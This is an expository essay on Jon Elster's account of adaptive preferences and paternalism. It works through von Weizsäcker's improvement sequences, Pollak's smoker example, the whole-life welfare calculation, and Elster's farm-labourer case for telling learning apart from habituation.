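# Elster on paternalism and changing preferences: whether the earlier or the later self should decide what counts as welfare

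## When preferences change, which ones measure welfare?

Welfare economics compares policies and institutions by how well off they leave people. Most welfare economists, and the philosophers known as preference utilitarians, judge how well off a person is by what that person prefers. This method works well when preferences stay the same, but it runs into trouble when the change being assessed also alters them. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster emphasized this problem in *Sour grapes: utilitarianism and the genesis of wants* (1982).

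Suppose a woman lives in town A and would rather live there than in town B. Her employer transfers her to B. Two years later she prefers living in B and turns down an offer to go back. She is not confused at either time. Whether the move was good for her depends on whether we judge it by the preferences of her earlier self or her later self, meaning the same woman before and after her preferences changed. She ended up with the worse option according to her earlier preferences and the better one according to her later preferences. Economists call the first judgement "ex ante" and the second "ex post". Her new liking for B is an induced preference, one she has because of the situation she lives in.

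Some apparent changes of preference are harmless because only a belief has changed. If she disliked B only because she thought it had no decent schools, and then found that it had several, she wanted the same things from a town all along. Some authors hold that all preference change is roughly like this, with stable preferences underneath. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) lists reasons to doubt this view. Researchers have successfully explained changes in behaviour by habit, parental influence and imitation, and changes in the body, such as in blood sugar, go along with changes in what people seek out. It would be a stretch to describe all these changes as people learning facts.

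### The preference-satisfaction view

On the preference-satisfaction view, a person is better off the more fully they get what they prefer. A preference is satisfied when the preferred thing happens, whether or not the person feels satisfied. If someone wants her letters to reach her brother, her preference is satisfied once they arrive, even if she never finds out. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (2025) compares the view with its two usual rivals. Mental-state theorists measure welfare by happiness or pleasure, while objective-list theorists measure it by goods such as health, education and friendship, whether or not the person wants them.

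Economists turned to preferences because pleasure was hard to measure. In the nineteenth century they mostly assumed that people pursue pleasure, and that to prefer X to Y is to get more pleasure from X. Vilfredo Pareto objected in 1909 that nobody could accurately measure pleasure, so social scientists should confine themselves to rankings. In 1934 John Hicks and Roy Allen went further and argued for dropping quantities of utility, to free economics from the psychology of pleasure. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. Most economists did not go that far, but they kept the practical advantage that an observer can often infer what people prefer from what they choose. Utilitarian philosophers, who had their own doubts about pleasure as the measure of a good life, also adopted preferences.

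The view also had a moral attraction because it seemed to rule out paternalism. An economist who measures welfare by a list of goods has to draw up the list, and one who measures it by happiness has to assume that an outsider can, at least in principle, assess how happy someone is. An economist who measures it by preferences lets each person set the standard. The economist takes people's wants as given and asks how far each arrangement would meet them, without having to tell anyone what they ought to want.

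Milton Friedman gave the best-known statement of the practice, which Albert and Hahnel quote and dispute in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*. Friedman calls it a division of labour: "The economist has little to say about the formation of wants", which belongs to the psychologist, and the economist traces the consequences of whatever wants there are. He adds that the abstraction must be justified by what it explains and predicts. This defends treating wants as fixed in order to explain behaviour, but it gives no reason to think that wants, wherever they came from, are the right measure of how well someone's life is going. A model could predict the woman's choices perfectly in both towns without showing whether the transfer did her any good.

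Albert and Hahnel reply that economists cannot compare economic systems without studying how those systems form preferences. They draw on the German economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, who gave a technical version of this worry in 1971. The central theorems of welfare economics concern Pareto optimality, a state in which nobody can move up their own ranking of outcomes unless somebody else moves down theirs. The theorems assume fixed tastes, though von Weizsäcker thought that they still hold if tastes change for reasons unrelated to the economy. But if what people consume today affects what they like tomorrow, a person no longer has a single ranking, and it is unclear what the theorems establish.

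Few philosophers now defend measuring welfare by the satisfaction of just any preference. People want things out of ignorance, or want things that defeat their other aims, so philosophers usually filter the preferences first (called "laundering") or replace them with the ones a person would have after careful, calm deliberation with all the relevant facts. The Stanford entry points out that there is no easy way to work out what those would be. A further problem is that the woman in the example could know everything about both towns, at both dates, and still rank them differently each time.

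### Ordinal and cardinal utility

Much of the later argument turns on what the numbers called "utilities" mean. Here are some for the two selves:

| | Life in A | Life in B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier self | 10 | 6 |
| Later self | 3 | 5 |

Ordinal utility only ranks options for one person. Read this way, the first line means that the earlier self prefers A, and the second that the later self prefers B. Only the order of the numbers within each line matters, so 2 and 1 in the first line would express the same preferences as 10 and 6. It therefore makes no sense to ask whether the earlier self's 10 is more than the later self's 5, and someone who accepts only ordinal utility can just report that the two selves disagree.

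Cardinal utility here means amounts that can be added and compared across people and times. Suppose the numbers in the table are cardinal. Before the transfer, the woman lived in A with a taste for A, and had 10. Afterwards she lives in B with a taste for B, and has 5. The move halved her welfare, although she is right to refuse to go back, since A would now give her only 3. If the 5 were 12, both rankings would stay the same, but the move would be a gain. Whether she gained or lost therefore depends on information that the ordinal reading leaves out. Elster credits the philosopher G. A. Cohen with showing him the importance of the difference between ordinal and cardinal utility.

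The word "cardinal" can mislead, because modern decision theorists use it in a weaker sense. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, building on earlier work by Frank Ramsey, showed how to derive numbers for the strength of a person's preferences from the gambles that person would accept. As with temperatures, the differences between these numbers are meaningful, but the zero point is arbitrary. One can therefore subtract 6 from both entries in the first line, leaving 4 and 0, and describe the earlier self just as accurately. But the move then takes the woman from 4 to 5, which is a gain instead of a loss. Comparing the two selves requires the older, stronger kind of cardinal utility, with a common scale for both, which Pareto said nobody could measure. Recent work on happiness and life satisfaction has made some researchers more hopeful about measuring it, though a measure of happiness does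 not obviously show how far people get what they prefer.

### Judging a preference and overriding a choice

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin defines paternalism as interfering with a person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, only because one believes it will improve their welfare or otherwise promote their good.

People who write about changing preferences often fail to distinguish judging that a preference is a poor guide to someone's welfare from overriding that person's choice. A friend might think the woman has merely got used to B, and that her contentment there shows little about whether B is good for her. The friend may be wrong, even condescending, but hasn't interfered with anything, so Dworkin's first condition for paternalism isn't met.

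A law can also override a person's choice while taking her preferences at face value. For example, a seat belt law may apply to a driver who cares more about safety than convenience but still doesn't buckle up. Dworkin calls the view that permits interference only with people's means, not their ends, weak paternalism. A strong paternalist would also require a helmet for a motorcyclist who really does prefer the wind in his hair, on the ground that his ends are mistaken. The distinction between soft and hard paternalism concerns how far the person acts knowingly and voluntarily. In John Stuart Mill's example, a man is about to step onto a damaged bridge and nobody can warn him in a language he understands. A soft paternalist would hold him back only to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him go if he did. A hard paternalist thinks it may sometimes be right to stop him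 even if he knows.

People confuse the two acts partly because of the preference-satisfaction view. If a person's preferences are the only measure of her welfare, an analyst who sets some of them aside seems bound to replace them with someone else's opinion. The Stanford entry on preferences warns that laundering carries this risk, since paternalism is hard to avoid when others decide which of a person's preferences count. In *Jon Elster's Sour Grapes*, which looks back at Elster's book after thirty-five years, Schliesser likewise credits the book with opening up questions about experts and the people they theorise about.

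Still, moving from judging a preference to overriding it requires more premises than people usually supply. The would-be paternalist must know better than the woman does what would be good for her, which does not follow from her preference being unreliable. The interference must also do more good than harm. If having one's decisions respected is itself part of a good life, then interfering does some harm to the very welfare it aims to raise. A Kantian, who thinks one must always respect the rational agency of other adults, will object even when the interference does more good than harm.

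Some government decisions also change people's preferences without overriding anyone's individual choice. A government deciding where to build a railway, or how fast to encourage industry, will change the tastes of the people affected whatever it does, and it needs some way of telling whether they end up better off. Elster opens the 1982 essay with a question of this kind, asking why the satisfaction of wants should be the criterion of justice and social choice when the process that shapes the wants may already have pre-empted the choice. He thinks the problem extends beyond utilitarianism. John Rawls's theory of justice relies on "primary goods", such as income and liberties, in place of preferences, but Elster notes that even Rawls needs preferences to compare two bundles when one has more of one good and less of another.

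### The possible answers

Which preferences should count, then? The candidates are these:

- The earlier self decides, because hers were the preferences in force when the question of moving came up.
- The later self decides, because she is the one who has to live with the result.
- Both selves count, so that a change is an improvement only if the two agree on it or if a cardinal comparison of their satisfactions favours it.
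- The better informed self decides, because she knows what both lives are like.
- The autonomous preference decides, that is, the one that is the person's own because of how she came to have it.
- Neither self decides, and welfare has to rest on something other than preferences.

The answers overlap in practice. The woman's later self is also the better informed one, having lived in both towns, so the two answers give different results only in other cases.

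### Elster and the two theories of rationality

Elster worked on these questions mainly in three texts. *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) deals with self-binding, in which people restrict their own future options. His 1982 essay in Amartya Sen and Bernard Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and Beyond* introduces adaptive preferences, which adjust to what is available without the person intending it. *Sour Grapes* (1983) continues the argument of the first book and returns to the essay's question in its third chapter. Brian Barry, reviewing *Sour Grapes* in the London Review of Books, thought Elster distinctive for combining philosophical sharpness with a close knowledge of current history, social science and psychology.

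Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, describes Elster's theories of rational choice as roughly the economist's own with a twist, and gives his attention to changing preferences as an example. The twist depends on the distinction between thin and broad theories of rationality that Elster draws in *Rationality*, the opening chapter of his 1983 book.

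The thin theory requires a person's beliefs to be consistent with each other, her desires to be consistent with each other, and her action to be consistent with both. A stamp collector in the Stanford entry on preferences fails this test because she prefers stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A. She will pay ten cents to swap any stamp for one she prefers. Starting with A, she pays a dealer to exchange it for C, then pays to exchange C for B, and then pays to exchange B for A. She ends up with her original stamp and thirty cents less, and the dealer can repeat the same trades.

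The woman who moved, by contrast, never holds circular preferences. She ranks A above B at one date and B above A at another, but each ranking is consistent, so she satisfies the thin theory in both towns. Mongin makes the general point that the thin theory can handle a succession of different preferences by treating each as stable for the time being, but cannot analyse the change itself. Its basic vocabulary even suggests that there should be nothing to analyse, because economists describe a person's options and her ranking of them separately, as if the options had no influence on the ranking.

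The broad theory also requires that beliefs rest on the available evidence and that desires meet some comparable standard. Elster proposes that "autonomy is for desires what judgment is for belief". He means this to be less than a full theory of the true and the good. A desire can be a person's own without being admirable, just as a well-founded belief can turn out false. So under the broad theory, one can find fault with how a preference arose without first deciding what everyone ought to want.

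The half about belief is much easier to specify than the half about desire. In the 1982 essay Elster admits that he cannot define autonomous wants. He can name many processes that produce non-autonomous wants, but he will not call a want autonomous just because none of them produced it. Mongin thinks part of the trouble is that Elster tries to stay as close as he can to the thin theory even while working on the broad one, and that he is at his best when he drops this caution and addresses the broad theory on its own terms.

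## The non-smoker who becomes a heavy smoker by small steps

In 1971 von Weizsäcker proposed a way of judging changes of taste that stays within the thin theory. It requires knowing how a person ranks her options at each date, but doesn't require a common scale of welfare for her earlier and later selves or a view about how her tastes arose.

Von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, compares judging by changeable tastes to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. The rod may still be useful if we know how it changes. The woman with the two towns would not have chosen to move from A to B in one go. But if there were a string of villages between the towns, she might gladly move to the first, where she could afford a garden. Once she was used to it, she might prefer the second, and so on until she reached B. This is an improvement sequence,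 a series of steps each of which she prefers by the tastes she has when she takes it. If she could get from A to B in this way, but not from B to A, von Weizsäcker would call B the better place, at least "in a certain sense".

Under the proposal, neither self has final authority. When the two disagree, the economist looks for a route that the woman would agree to at every point.

### Pollak's smoker

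The economist Robert Pollak rejected this proposal in the 1970s, using an example that Albert and Hahnel quote. A non-smoker would rather not smoke than smoke three packs a day, but he would rather smoke half a pack than none. Once he is used to half a pack, he still doesn't want three, but he would like a whole one. He carries on like this until he is a heavy smoker. Every step was an improvement by the tastes he had at the time, so he is better off by von Weizsäcker's criterion, which Pollak was "loath" to conclude.

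A formula makes the example exact. Let s be the number of packs he smokes today, up to a maximum of three, and h the number he smoked yesterday. His utility today is

−|s − h − ½| − h

The first part measures how far he is from the amount he would like best, which is half a pack more than yesterday. The second part, −h, subtracts the harm that yesterday's smoking does him today, such as a cough or a weaker response to nicotine, and nothing he does today can change it.

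| Packs yesterday | None today | Same as yesterday | Half a pack more | Three packs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −½ | −½ | 0 | −2½ |
| ½ | −1½ | −1 | −½ | −2½ |
| 1 | −2½ | −1½ | −1 | −2½ |
| 1½ | −3½ | −2 | −1½ | −2½ |
| 2 | −4½ | −2½ | −2 | −2½ |
| 2½ | −5½ | −3 | −2½ | −2½ |
| 3 | −6½ | −3½ | (over the limit) | −3½ |

His choices depend only on comparisons within a row. On the first day he prefers half a pack (0) to none (−½), and strongly prefers none to three packs (−2½). On each later day, smoking half a pack more than the day before is better by ½ than smoking the same amount, so he reaches three packs on the sixth day. He would then refuse to stop, because smoking three packs again gives him −3½ and smoking none gives him −6½. His ranking of none and three packs reverses at a pack a day, where he is indifferent between them.

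The "same as yesterday" column shows his daily utility if he keeps smoking the same amount. It falls from −½ for someone who never smokes to −3½ for someone who always smokes three packs. Each extra half-pack raises his utility by ½ on the first day and then lowers it by 1 once his tastes have adjusted.

This decline is meaningful only if the numbers are cardinal. Changing −h to +h adds the same amount to every entry in a row, so the order within each row stays the same, but his settled utility now rises from −½ to 2½. The new formula could describe someone learning the piano, who always wants to practise half an hour longer than she did yesterday and enjoys playing more the more she has practised. An observer who saw only their choices couldn't tell whether the smoker or the pianist was becoming better off.

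Pollak distinguishes two kinds of ranking. A conditional ranking covers what a person can choose now, taking the past as given, like a single row of the table. An unconditional ranking also compares pasts, so it places a smoker with three packs above or below a non-smoker with none. Pollak thinks welfare economics needs the unconditional kind, but that nobody can infer it from what people buy.

If someone will go from zero to three packs in small steps but not in one large step, Pollak takes this as a sign that the person doesn't understand how habits form, not that three packs are better. That seems right about the smoker. But the pianist may understand habits no better than the smoker does, and her small steps do leave her better off. So an improvement sequence is weak evidence either way about whether the end point is better.

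Elster discussed this in *Ulysses and the Sirens* under the heading "Endogenous change of preferences", meaning change that results from a person's own situation and choices. Albert and Hahnel quote him as finding in such change both "a promise of improvement and a danger of inconsistency". It interests him because it combines intention with causation. A person chooses each step for reasons, but the laws that alter his preferences work "behind the back" of the person choosing. He can only try to anticipate them, as Aristotle advised.

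In another book, *Logic and Society*, Elster imagined a landscape in which one can walk from any point to any lower one, while the hills rise and sink with every step. The places the walker can reach depend on how each step reshapes the ground, and some may become permanently unreachable. Elster was writing about how possibilities change, but the image fits the smoker well. Three packs a day is uphill at the start, but by the time he gets there, not smoking is uphill, and no series of downhill steps leads back to it.

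### Tastes that lead in a circle

The smoker ends up in a new state, but someone with counteradaptive preferences, who wants whatever she does not have, can end up where she started. For example, she may prefer London whenever she is in Paris, and Paris whenever she is in London. She moves from Paris to London and then back, each time to the city she prefers at that point. By von Weizsäcker's criterion, both moves are improvements, so Paris is better than Paris. If she pays for each move, she also ends up poorer, much like the stamp collector who traded in a circle.

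Von Weizsäcker (2005), in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, agrees that a series of improvements which ends where it began can't count as progress. He therefore looks for a pattern of taste change that makes such circles impossible, and finds it in people who grow attached to what they have. If a man living in Berlin would prefer Paris, he will prefer it even more once he has moved there and got used to it. Formally, for any two options x and y, a person who prefers y to x when her tastes have settled at x must also prefer y to x when her tastes have settled at y. The same must hold when she finds y at least as good as x. People with fixed tastes meet this condition automatically, and so does the woman with the two towns.

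Von Weizsäcker calls these "adaptive preferences", but "status-quo-favouring preferences" is a safer name because his idea, unlike Elster's, applies equally to people who could live wherever they liked.

Such tastes would prevent circles because, whenever the person moves, the place she has left starts to look worse compared with the place she is in. A new option has to outweigh her growing attachment to her current place before she will move again. Von Weizsäcker therefore expects her to be choosier about changes than someone with fixed, consistent tastes, who never moves in a circle.

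That argument isn't enough, as von Weizsäcker shows with a set of three options:

- When she is used to A, she ranks B first, then A, then C.
- When she is used to B, she ranks C first, then B, then A.
- When she is used to C, she ranks A first, then C, then B.

Each ranking is consistent, and her tastes favour the status quo at every step. For instance, she still prefers B to A once she is used to B. Yet she will move from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A, because getting used to C raises A from the bottom of her ranking to the top. The definition allows this because it covers only the place she has just left and the place she has just reached.

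To rule out such cases, von Weizsäcker adds three conditions on how people rank baskets of goods:

- **Continuity:** a small enough change in the baskets or in a person's tastes never overturns a preference.
- **Non-satiation:** people always prefer to have more of every good.
- **Regularity:** this limits how two sets of tastes can differ. An indifference curve joins baskets that a person finds equally good. With two goods, if curves belonging to different tastes pass through the same basket, they must either be identical or meet nowhere else. With more than two goods, there must also be no need for detours. If she can get from x to z by way of y, improving each time, she can also get there by way of some mixture of x and z.

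The three-option example doesn't meet the last condition if A, B and C are towns, since nobody can live in a mixture of A and C.

Under these conditions, von Weizsäcker proves that tastes favouring the status quo never produce a circular improvement sequence, at least in a simplified model where today's tastes depend only on the previous period's consumption. With two goods, getting used to more of one shifts a person's tastes further towards it, which prevents the sort of leap A makes in the example. With more than two goods, he keeps replacing the steps of an improvement sequence with mixtures until the whole sequence lies in a plane, where the two-good proof applies.

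His second theorem goes in the opposite direction. Suppose there are no circular improvement sequences, and what a person ends up buying at given prices and income does not depend on her initial tastes. Then her tastes must favour the status quo, and there is a single unchanging ranking of baskets, which he calls V. Basket y ranks above basket x in V exactly when some improvement sequence leads from x to y. V resembles the fixed utility function of traditional economics, and an economist could in principle work it out from her long-run purchases. If her initial tastes do affect what she ends up buying, she may settle on the best of the nearby options and miss a better one further off.

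The result, as von Weizsäcker sums it up in *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (2014), is that improvement sequences avoid circles if and only if preferences have this pattern. The 1971 theorem covered only two goods, and Pollak showed that with more than two, the long-run utility function it relied on exists only in special cases. The later proofs cover any number of goods, but the chapter *Improvement Sequences* in von Weizsäcker's *Freedom and Adaptive Preferences* (2024) still relies on the extra assumptions.

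None of this helps with the smoker, whose tastes favour the status quo in von Weizsäcker's sense. He will accept any increase of less than a pack, and once he is used to the new amount he still prefers it to the old one. His choices never lead him back to where he started, because a three-pack smoker never wants to smoke less. The one-good formula does violate the non-satiation condition, since a non-smoker doesn't want unlimited cigarettes, but Pollak considered his own version of the story "entirely consistent" with von Weizsäcker's 1971 assumptions. For this smoker, V ranks three packs a day highest and not smoking lowest.

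The smoker violates an assumption that von Weizsäcker uses only to give a quick proof of the first theorem. The assumption is that utility is cardinal and that a basket never gives a person more utility than it does once her tastes have settled on it. Each move then raises her utility, and getting used to the new basket either raises it further or leaves it unchanged, so she can't end up back where she began. The pianist fits this assumption, but the smoker loses 1 unit of utility every time he gets used to another half-pack. If the assumption were true of everyone, improvement sequences would be a good guide to welfare. But to know whether it is true of someone, an economist has to compare how well off the person is under different tastes, and von Weizsäcker hoped to avoid such comparisons.

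### Vanberg's objections

Without that cardinal assumption, von Weizsäcker needs another way to connect the sequence with the person's good. In what he calls the Improvement Axiom, he assumes that people prefer following an improvement sequence to staying where they are, even though they know their tastes will change on the way, provided they expect that it won't bring them back to the start. He thinks this is a weak assumption, and it is the only place he compares one set of tastes with another. Other economists, including Gary Becker and Amartya Sen, have appealed to meta-preferences, a person's ranking of her possible preferences. Von Weizsäcker objects that this brings back fixed preferences at a higher level.

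The economist Christoph Vanberg, in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, doubts that the axiom is true. People may well agree to a sequence that ends with them enjoying the piano. With alcohol and tobacco, it is much less plausible that people would choose the whole sequence in advance, even though these tastes favour the status quo. A non-smoker might turn down the first half-pack because he could see that it would lead to heavy smoking.

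Vanberg also finds a missing step in the argument. The axiom concerns preferences between whole sequences, while V ranks the baskets themselves. Someone could prefer going from x through y to z over staying at x, and still rank x above z. To conclude that z is better, the economist must add an assumption that von Weizsäcker never states, namely that the end of a preferred sequence is better than its beginning, even if the person disagrees at the beginning.

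Von Weizsäcker gives two arguments that people's tastes do in fact favour the status quo. The first is that research on consumer demand suggests people who have bought more of a good in the past tend to want more of it now. The second is that institutions are stable and behaviour is predictable, neither of which he would expect if tastes were counteradaptive. Vanberg grants that the idea captures a good deal of human psychology, but replies that the second argument excludes only one alternative, and there could be others. He adds that a fuller theory of habits would distinguish a person's preferences from the rewards of acting on them. That distinction is crucial in the smoker's formula, because the reward is negative and has no effect on what he chooses on the day.

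Vanberg also worries about liberty. If V is the correct ranking, a person who refuses to jump straight from x to z is wrong about her own good, and a policy maker might feel entitled to force her to make the jump, as a parent makes a child practise the piano. In Pollak's example, the same reasoning would support making non-smokers smoke three packs a day.

In a 1971 passage that Albert and Hahnel quote, von Weizsäcker denies that any group should dictate society's values from a "superior" point of view. But he thinks some changes are good even though most people would have rejected them beforehand, and he praises markets for letting entrepreneurs introduce products that the public approves of only later. Viktor Vanberg suggests that if free choice is what matters, economists don't need V. They can adopt what he calls "choice individualism" and hold that people should choose for themselves,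 a position that doesn't depend on how tastes change.

Even if nobody ever used V to coerce anyone, though, it would still misjudge the smoker.

### Judging whole lives

Pollak considered another remedy, which von Weizsäcker had suggested at the end of his 1971 paper. We ask whether the person would make the change if he fully considered its effect on his later tastes, rather than whether he prefers each step when he takes it.

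We can apply this to the smoker by adding up the numbers for each day. On the way to three packs he gets 0, −½, −1, −1½, −2 and −2½, a total of −7½, and after that −3½ every day. If he never starts, he gets −½ every day. Smoking puts him ahead for the first two days, but the totals are level after three, and then he falls further behind every day. Over thirty days he gets −91½ as a smoker and −15 as a non-smoker. So if he cares equally about every day and expects to live a long time, he will refuse the first half-pack. Starting would be worthwhile only in the last day or two of his life.

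The economist Herbert Gintis, whose work Albert and Hahnel discuss at length, made this kind of foresight central to his account. Gintis thought people have preferences about their own preferences. Someone who is indifferent to poetry might want to become fond of it, because poetry is cheap and its readers seem to get a lot out of it, and she would weigh these benefits against the effort of acquiring the taste. Her choices today then depend partly on what she wants to be like later.

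Albert and Hahnel turn this into a formal model. A person's utility in each period depends on her personality, skills, knowledge and values, which depend on her past consumption and work. Her lifetime welfare is a weighted sum of her utility in all periods. Every choice therefore has a "preference fulfillment effect", which is how well it meets her current preferences, and a "preference development effect", which comes from how it changes her. For the smoker, the first half-pack has a fulfillment effect of +½ today. If he then stays at half a pack, the development effect is a loss of ½ on every later day. An economist who counted only the fulfillment effect would conclude that smoking was good for him.

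They prove that welfare economists who ignore development effects will systematically misjudge how choices affect people, and they compare this with the older mistake of overlooking that work also trains the worker. They also prove that rational people who know how their tastes form will deliberately cultivate a liking for things they expect to be cheap. This undermines the common practice of praising an economy for giving people what they want, since people may have trained themselves to want what is available.

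Even so, the main theorems still hold with foresight. Gintis thought that an economy with changing tastes could follow several paths, and that a planning board might have to pick one. Albert and Hahnel take him to mean that some of these paths would not be Pareto optimal, and they argue that with perfect foresight every competitive equilibrium would be Pareto optimal.

Perfect foresight is a strong assumption, though. Gintis pointed out that people have only indirect evidence of how satisfied they would be with tastes they don't yet have. He dismissed as useless the thought experiment of putting someone through every possible set of tastes and asking which she liked best. Albert and Hahnel admit that such knowledge is wildly unrealistic, but reply that welfare theory is about what fully informed and rational people would choose, and that describing what people actually do is a separate task.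 This is a reasonable defence of the model as a standard, but it gives an economist little help in applying that standard to a real smoker, whose choices don't reveal the numbers in the table.

Foresight also doesn't settle how much the later days should count. Albert and Hahnel let each person discount the future at her own rate. Suppose, ignoring the end of his life, that the smoker gives each day a fixed fraction of the weight he gives the day before. His first half-pack brings a gain of ½ today and a loss of ½ on every later day. If the fraction is above one half, the later losses outweigh the gain and he never starts. If it is below one half, the gain is larger, and since the same calculation applies to each further half-pack, he goes all the way to three packs knowing exactly what will happen. (A "day" could stand for a month or a year, if habits take that long to form.) A sufficiently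 impatient man therefore passes the whole-life test and still becomes a heavy smoker. The calculation also uses the discount rate he has on the first day, so although he may wish by the thirtieth day that he had been more patient, that wish gets no weight.

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn makes a more general objection in *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail*. He argues that all the economists' models of foreseen preference change have the same basic form, and he describes two examples, one in which preferences change because beliefs do and one in which the preferences themselves change. Each example fits two stories, and the sensible plan differs between them. If he is right, a person could know everything in the model and still not know what to do.

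Pollak hesitated over the whole-life test because using it could be paternalistic. He agreed that it would be right for a person who could be brought to see how habits form. But his smoker is short-sighted, and if the smoker "insists on being myopic", it is less clear why anyone should judge his welfare by a calculation he won't make. Pollak found it "tempting to take a paternalistic view" and use the test anyway. Albert and Hahnel favour the test but are also uneasy about experts. Gintis had speculated that psychological testing might one day identify people's goals for their own development better than they could themselves. Albert and Hahnel answer that people have a right to decide what kind of people to become.

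Whether stopping the smoker would be paternalistic, and in what way, depends on why he fails to look ahead. He may not know that half a pack will leave him wanting more. He is then like the man at Mill's damaged bridge. Someone can tell him, and if he then turns down the cigarettes, nobody has overruled him. But he may already know this and care about tomorrow less than half as much as today. Then he has done the whole-life calculation with his own weights, and it came out in favour of smoking. Anyone who wants to stop him for his own good has to argue that he is wrong to care so little about his future. That is a claim about his ends, so stopping him would be what Dworkin calls strong paternalism.

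## The farm worker who comes to like the city

Pollak's smoker acquires his tastes through his own choices, half a pack at a time. In the 1982 essay, Elster considers a change that comes all at once and may be someone else's doing. A farm labourer would rather stay in the countryside than move to the city. Suppose the authorities transfer him anyway, and a few years later he prefers the city.

The case comes from the question of whether low farm wages prove that farm workers are badly off. Farm work may pay less than factory work for a long time where people can't easily move between regions, but a labourer may like being his own master, or like things that are cheaper in the country. Suppose he earns 100 a week on the farm and could earn 130 in a factory. If he is free to move but stays, country life must be worth at least 30 a week to him. The standard conclusion is that transferring him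 would lower his welfare, and society's too if nothing else changes.

Amartya Sen questioned this in 1975, in a passage that Elster quotes, writing that people's preferences about where and how to live usually come from past experience and that "an initial reluctance to move does not imply a perpetual dislike". How much the 30 should count in employment policy therefore depends on how far the labourer's tastes will change after he moves. If two years later someone would have to pay him to leave the city, the 30 reflected only his initial reluctance to move.

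On what Elster calls a natural reading, this means that the transfer is good if the labourer prefers the city afterwards, so the later self decides. Sen's own words are more cautious. They concern the weight to give a wage gap, and someone could accept them and still think that the labourer's unhappy first year in the city counts against the move. But the bolder claim matters more for paternalism, because officials can use it to argue that a move is for the workers' own good. Officials who move workers only to raise factory output are not paternalists by Dworkin's definition, but they become paternalists when they justify the move by saying that the labourer will later be glad of it.

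### Learning or getting used to it

Elster replies that we first need to know why the labourer changed his mind. He may have learned something. Perhaps he expected to hate working indoors among strangers, and found that he liked the company. Or he may have got used to the city and accepted what he couldn't change, which Elster calls habituation and resignation.

If the farm worker came to prefer the city by learning about it, Elster is happy to go by the later preference. He even thinks such changes are "positively required" by ethics, because social choice would be inadequate if it ignored what people find out by trying things. A utilitarian can allow for this with a small amendment, judging situations by people's informed preferences instead of whatever preferences they happen to have. The preferences of someone who "knows both sides of the question" then count for more than those of someone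 who has tried only one.

Suppose instead that the labourer's preferences change through habituation, so that he would come to prefer the city after a few years there, and the farm again after a few years back. If we trust the later self, moving him to the city is an improvement because he will end up approving of it, and moving him back is an improvement for the same reason. Swapping him with a factory worker who has the opposite history would benefit both men, and so would swapping them back. By this rule, every transfer is good as long as people stay long enough to settle. Read this way, Sen's argument implies that "we do not have to bother with preferences at all", which Elster regards as the breakdown of utilitarianism, not an extension of it.

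Judging each move by the preferences a person has before it is no better. By that standard, the labourer should stay on the farm while he lives there, but once someone has moved him to the city, he should stay in the city. His tastes favour the status quo, in von Weizsäcker's sense, so we learn little more from his ranking than where he lives. Von Weizsäcker would look for an improvement sequence between the two places, while Elster looks at how the preference came about.

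Elster's argument is aimed at utilitarians who use only ordinal utility. With cardinal utility, one can compare how well country life satisfies a man with country tastes and how well city life satisfies a man with city tastes, and one may satisfy him more. Elster grants this, though he thinks that adding up satisfaction leads to worse trouble when applied to a whole society. The cautious version of Sen's point also holds if utility is cardinal. Suppose the labourer has a miserable year after every move before his tastes adjust. Moving to the city may be worth a bad year, since the extra 30 a week goes on for decades, but moving back would mean a second bad year and lower pay. So not every transfer is justified. Judging this requires someone to weigh the misery of the first year against the satisfactions of a man who by then wants different things.

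### Moving him back

How could anyone tell learning from habituation? Elster proposes to look at what would happen if the labourer went back:

| | On the farm, before the move | After some years in the city | After some years back on the farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| He learned about the city | Prefers the farm | Prefers the city | Prefers the city |
| He got used to the city | Prefers the farm | Prefers the city | Prefers the farm |

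The two rows differ only in the last column. What he learned stays with him on the farm, although learning more might change his mind again. A preference that came from habit fades once he has new habits.

Elster knows that the test can go wrong in both directions. Some addictions are irreversible, so a lasting change doesn't prove that anyone learned anything. A labourer who starts drinking heavily in the city may still crave drink back on the farm, but the craving doesn't show whether drink is good for him. Elster also says that it is easy to think of ways learning could be undone, though he doesn't describe any. The labourer might forget, after ten years of milking cows, what he had enjoyed about the city. Or he might discover on his return how much he had missed the quiet. His preferences would then follow the bottom row of the table, even though he had learned something each time he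 moved.

In a sense, nobody can go back. *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (2021) considers changes such as growing up, becoming a professor, or going from Syrian refugee to American citizen. People can leave a job or even a family, but the experience will already have affected them, and they will have missed other opportunities because of it. A labourer who returns to the farm has still lived in a city. If that were enough to make a change irreversible, every move would pass the test, including one that taught him nothing. So the test must be only whether the old preference comes back.

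Even then, the answer depends on how long we wait. If he spent twenty years in the city, his city habits may take ten to fade, and a researcher who visited the farm after six months would mistake habit for learning. The test is also awkward to carry out, because it means removing a man from where he now wants to be. We could instead ask other workers who went back, but those who chose to return are probably the ones who liked the city least.

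Mongin objects on more theoretical grounds that the thin theory can't separate learning from habit, so Elster relies on a divided self, which Mongin finds relevant but "sketchy", and at odds with the view that rationality is only consistency. This seems a fair criticism of the theory, though it doesn't make the distinction between learning and habit unreal. A man who has learned something can usually say what it was. If the labourer says that the city has a library and that he can see a doctor the same day, he is giving reasons that somebody on the farm could check. If he can say only that he wouldn't know what to do with himself in the country now, habit looks more likely.

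Other changes in his preferences may also give a clue. Elster imagines that after the transfer the labourer reverses his ranking of different kinds of farming too, and now prefers the mechanised ones he used to rank lowest. This reversal fails the partial test of autonomy that Elster proposes later in the essay. Factory work could have taught him a great deal about factories, but it is hard to see how it taught him which kind of farm he would like to work on.

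### Whose informed preferences?

Elster defines informed preferences as those of the people concerned, not of "some superior body", and they are informed by the person's own experience. An official therefore cannot use the term to justify paternalism by claiming to know more than the labourer and inferring that the labourer would prefer the city if he knew as much. Informed preferences differ from ordinary ones at most in being more stable and harder to reverse. Elster also distinguishes them from meta-preferences, so the labourer need not have any view about which tastes it would be good to have.

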